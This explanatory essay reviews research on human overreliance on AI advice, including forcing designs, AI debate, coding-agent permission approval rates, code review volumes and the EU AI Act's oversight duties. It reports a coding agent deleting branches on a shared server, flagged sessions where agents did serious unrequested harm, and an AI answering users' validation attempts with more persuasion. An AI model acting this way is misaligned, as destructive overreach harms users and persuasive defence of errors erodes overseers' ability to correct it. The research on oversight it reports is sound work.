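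Across all meals, accuracy with forcing and with the simple designs differed by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The figures imply that when the AI was right, participants found the main source about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with forcing. At these rates, forcing helps only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. These estimates are rough because the overall difference is so small and uncertain.

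Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, but on average they did not trust or like them significantly less. Higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, so users' ratings are again a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition") with people who enjoy it less. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others.

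The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased how often both groups found the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, so the people who seem to benefit most might be the first to turn them off.

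Later experiments suggest that answering first, which gives people something to compare the AI's answer with, protects them only partly. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then received one of six kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 94 of their 203 right answers. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers.

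In the same experiment, showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy, but having the AI ask questions to prompt reflection did not improve it significantly. Only 18 participants received each kind of support, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the reader to complete the reasoning. In one of its two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. At least in these tasks, making the advice easier to check worked better than making people do more of the checking themselves.

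It is also unclear how long the benefits of forcing last. Zhang and Reicherts report that people increasingly overrelied on an AI that made recommendations, even when they used it in short sessions spread over a longer period. Forcing might prevent this increase, or people might get used to the 30-second wait and do something else during it. Single-session experiments can't show which would happen.

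### Critiques and debate

People who can't find an error on their own may still recognize one when it is pointed out to them. This is the idea behind having AI criticize AI advice, or having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges.

Critiques can help people find errors. In 2022, William Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. In 2024, another OpenAI team, led by Nat McAleese, trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it reported some problems that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

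A critic's false alarms matter more as the original advice improves. The patient could do worse by rejecting everything the critic objects to than by accepting all the advice, and the same is true of her own doubts. But if the critic objected to one particular entry in the knee table, she would know where to look, which could cut her checking from two hours to five minutes.

In two early experiments on debate, published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues gave people arguments for competing answers to hard questions about long passages. The arguments did not make people more accurate, although in one experiment relevant extracts from the passage did.

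Debate has done better in experiments where the judges could not read the passage themselves. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and his colleagues, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between humans, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer that could be right or wrong. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and his colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs, compared with 60% for people with no help. A tool marked which quotations came from the passage, so judges could confirm those without reading it.

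In 2025, Salman Rahman and his colleagues extended the method to disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. Those who began with mainstream views improved more than skeptics did.

A debate works only if the debater with the right answer exposes the other's errors, and people who rely on a single helper have no second debater to do this. Chenglei Si and his colleagues asked people to check factual claims using either an AI's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. People worked faster with the explanations but tended to follow them even when the explanations were wrong. This overreliance fell when the AI argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, but people did no better with these two-sided arguments than with the passages.

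An AI can also defend its mistakes when people question them. Harvard D3, an institute that studies business and technology, describes research in which professionals tried to validate an AI's answers and the AI responded with more persuasion. Training an AI on the approval of hurried human judges can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

In the knee decision, a debate between surgery and exercise could expose the error about the 80% chance of relief. It might not reveal the plan to try exercise first, because each side would have a reason to argue for its own option. If one side argued that eight weeks of income matter little compared with years without pain, quoting a trial could not settle the question. The questions in the debate experiments all had right answers, so the results don't show whether a skilled debater would help her work out her priorities or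 would change them.

### Help with a person's own reasoning

An AI can give evidence for and against each option a person is considering instead of recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. In a later experiment by Thao Le, Miller and their colleagues, people who received such evidence were more accurate and overrelied on the AI less than people who received recommendations, but they rejected slightly more good advice.

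Zhang and Reicherts describe a similar approach for airline pilots deciding where to divert a flight. The pilots had said they would not trust AI blindly, but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. The researchers built a table that continuously collected information about nearby airports and highlighted possible problems. Pilots overrelied less with these hints than with recommendations, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both hints and recommendations, perhaps because the hints had already prepared them to judge the recommendation.

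Another of their experiments compared two AI systems for choosing investment funds. One recommended funds directly, while the other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have overlooked. People who received comments had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They also had less trouble deciding whether to trust the AI, since its comments referred to their own reasons, but they got fewer new ideas from it. Participants were evenly split on which system they preferred.

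Comments on a person's plan could help with reflection as well as analysis, because writing the plan requires her to say what she wants. The fund experiment doesn't test this well, since the researchers told participants what kind of investor to choose for. An earlier study came closer by having a chatbot ask experienced investors probing questions about their own intended investments. The questions led them to consider aspects of a decision they had neglected, but the chatbot used fixed rules and sometimes asked questions that had little to do with what the investor was thinking about.

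A patient could ask for the same kind of help by telling the chatbot "I would accept a lower chance of relief to keep working" and asking what follows. She would have to think about her priorities before she received anything useful, which might put off the people who most need to do so.

### Explanations that people avoid

These remedies all assume that people want to know whether the advice is sound. Chan (2026) tested this assumption in *Preference for Explainable AI* with participants who acted as loan officers. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans. In each pair, an AI rated one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could look at an explanation before they decided whom to fund.

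Some explanations revealed that the AI had penalized borrowers for being female or non-White. People who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender, so the effort of reading can't fully explain the avoidance. People seem to have avoided information that would have forced them to choose between their bonus and treating borrowers fairly.

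This resembles the way people in Luce's experiments avoided painful trade-offs. A shorter or clearer explanation would not remove this kind of unwillingness, and a clearer one might make it worse, because the loan officer would find the conflict harder to overlook.

In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations that would have improved their accuracy. They failed to think through how an explanation would combine with what they already knew. Showing explanations automatically, instead of behind a button, might help people who make this mistake, but a loan officer who would rather not know could still ignore the explanations.

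## Workplace records and surveys

The loan officers in Chan's experiments knew they were taking part in a study. Most people who use AI advice are not in a study, but they often leave records. A company that runs an AI system can count how often users approve the system's proposals, and an employer can measure how much AI-written work anyone reviews.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, changes and runs software on a person's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for permission before it modifies a file or runs a command, so users review its work in small pieces, sometimes hundreds a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August. Anthropic attributes these rates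 to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and another 20 are harmless but not what the user wants. A user who reads everything refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but lets through an average of 9.7 of the 10 dangerous requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or that the more demanding users switched to another way of working.

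People's settings are more informative because they record decisions not to be asked at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request for approval. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Someone who writes such a rule has noticed the requests and decided that answering them isn't worth the interruption, which fits the explanation that people are unwilling to check. That can be sensible if she is working on a copy she can restore, but a broad rule also covers commands she didn't anticipate when she wrote it.

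The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, since users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. Still, the difference suggests that people who approve nearly every command are still exercising some judgment. A plan is largely about what the user wants, which she knows best, whereas a command arrives in the middle of other work and its effects may be hard to see. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent set about deleting branches on a shared server. The command looked like what the user had asked for, so a person would have had to ask which branches it covered to catch the problem.

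### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also ran an experiment that helps interpret the 97%. It hired 1,053 testers to work on code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

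People approved dangerous commands in this setting. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and programmers whose own files were at risk might look more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose at random when that command appeared, the testers who got past 50 requests may have included more of those who click fastest.

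Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of those flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, the AI agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a working database. An AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure can't be applied to ordinary use.

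Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. In both articles, it explains why it is replacing manual approval with an automated check, and in the second it announces that the check will become the default for most subscribers. Evidence that people are bad at approving actions strengthens the case for that change. An agent that doesn't stop to ask can also run for longer, which makes it more useful and increases how much people use it. Anthropic also designed the test, chose the commands and published the results.

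The company's commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. That interest matters most when interpreting the approval rate, which could reflect either careful or careless use. The test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence, but a team without a commercial interest needs to repeat it, preferably with programmers working on their own projects.

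### Code review under a growing workload

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

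The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew so much, these shares are a misleading measure of how much reviewing people did. The table converts them into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

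| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Three a month is far below the limit of human attention. People seem instead to have spent about the same time on detailed review while the amount of code tripled.

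An approval without comment, like an approved command, is not clear evidence of a careless review, since the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read each time.

A comparison by He and colleagues of pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, found that AI-written code was no more likely than other code to go unreviewed. After the goal was announced, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to complete after the first human review. If people had skipped AI-written code because they trusted it, more of it would have gone unreviewed, so the decline in human review seems to have more to do with volume and company policy than with complacency about AI. The company moved much of the reviewing to automated tools,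 and late in the period it began to let some changes through without human review.

The decline had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the skipped reviews would have caught little, skipping them saved time and did little harm. But these measures only pick up problems that somebody notices soon, so they miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

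Studies of other repositories have found similar results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review at all. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. Neither analysis found that reviewers gave AI-written code fewer rounds, so the larger gap in scrutiny may be in the code that nobody reviews.

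### Conversations that hand over personal judgments

Code review is almost entirely analysis. Private conversations contain more evidence about reflection, because people ask what to do about a partner, a job or an illness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, hand over value judgments, or hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

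Each risk had four levels, from none to severe. For value judgments, the risk is moderate if a user regularly asks the AI to rule on right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgment. Each risk was severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% includes conversations that only encouraged false beliefs, so the share in which people handed over a judgment or decision is probably lower.

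In the conversations where users handed over value judgments to a moderate or severe degree, nearly all asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back against the answer. Others asked for complete messages to a partner or relative, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and appeared to use them almost unchanged. These users wanted the AI to decide and had not overlooked a hidden priority in its advice. Some may also have been in no state to decide alone, since such conversations were more common among users who showed signs of distress.

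A transcript can't show how much someone thought before the conversation. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband may have considered the question for months and want only a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself. They consider it harmful if the resulting judgment or action doesn't fit the person's own values, which the researchers usually couldn't observe.

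In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message that the AI had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to come back and tell it. The researchers found no confirmed case of someone adopting a value judgment that wasn't their own, but someone who had done so might never realize it.

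In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. A good rating given at the time is therefore weak evidence that the advice suited the person. The share of risky conversations in the rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma's team can't tell whether the users, the AI or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

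The classifiers add further uncertainty. They came within one level of human raters in over 95% of cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that often confused mild with moderate could meet that standard and still produce a badly wrong 8% figure. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Insurance claims refused in seconds

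A very short review time is stronger evidence of weak scrutiny than a high approval rate, because nobody can read a medical file in one second. In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims that didn't match an approved list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

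One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months. If she had spent all her normal working hours on them, about 340 in total, she could have given each one ten seconds. Doctors could not have solved this by being more conscientious. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped to create the system, told the reporters that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Processing an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests and treatments on the list.

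Under the simple rule for when checking is worthwhile, skipping the review could make sense for Cigna, but the patient risked paying for a wrong refusal. One man received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test his doctor had ordered, which confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

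Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. ProPublica said Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. In a later statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment and pays the vast majority of claims automatically. It also said that refusals through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims and that most patients owe nothing extra when one occurs.

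Patients have sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed parts of their proposed class action to go ahead and dismissed others, Courthouse News reported. In its answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, so the court had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

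Even if PxDx isn't AI, the case is relevant to AI advice because a doctor can sign a batch of AI recommendations in the same way. A reviewer may be unable to check, not want to, or not notice the need. The case suggests a fourth possibility, which is that an organization may give her so many decisions that her review is only a formality. This is a kind of inability, but more skill or motivation wouldn't help her.

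### What workers say about their own checking

Records of approvals and review times don't show what people were thinking, but researchers can ask them in surveys. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or about 59%. They were less likely to say so when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were more confident in their own.

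For most types of thinking, a majority of participants reported less effort with AI than without it. They also described shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from writing to fitting the AI's output into their own work.

Lee's team sorted the obstacles that participants mentioned into lack of awareness, motivation and ability, which correspond closely to the three explanations for shallow checking. Some participants trusted the AI on simple tasks and saw no need to check, some had no time or did not consider checking part of their job, and some didn't know enough about the subject to judge or improve the answer. The survey supports the view that all three occur at work, but it can't show how common each is, because people can't report a need to check that they never noticed.

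The link between trust and critical thinking could run in either direction. People may check less because they trust the AI, or trust it because they checked similar answers before and found them sound. Each participant rated both their trust and their critical thinking, so their mood or way of using the scale could have affected both ratings. Participants also chose their own examples, and one person may have taken "critical thinking" to mean reading an answer twice while another took it to mean tracing the answer's sources. No one checked whether the participants' work was correct.

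In March 2026, a Boston Consulting Group team led by Julie Bedard reported on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. About 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "AI brain fry", the team's term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. People whose AI tools required a lot of oversight reported about 12% more mental fatigue than those whose tools required little.

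We can't conclude from the survey that tired supervisors check badly. Jobs that require a lot of AI oversight may be more demanding in other ways. The medical students who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load, which suggests that fatigue may also be a sign that someone is checking. A programmer who approves every command without reading it might likewise report no fatigue. A better study would record people's fatigue during the working day and compare it with how many known errors they catch.

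### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The law specifically requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. The organization that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

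These duties fall on companies and public bodies, not on the individual reviewer. They concern what she is in a position to do, and Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision or number of cases she must examine. Awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself. The medical students knew that their alerts were sometimes wrong and still followed most of the false ones. A reviewer with 121,000 decisions in two months could be trained, authorized and fully aware of the bias, yet unable to check anything. A regulator could argue that such a workload violates the requirement that she be able to monitor the system, but that depends on how the article is interpreted.

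*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to establish that oversight is effective. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. Colorado's rules for hiring are more concrete. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, from January 2027 they will presume that an AI score influenced any decision whose reviewer saw it, unless the employer has evidence to the contrary, such as how much time the reviewer had and whether she could disagree.

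The European duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the duty will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
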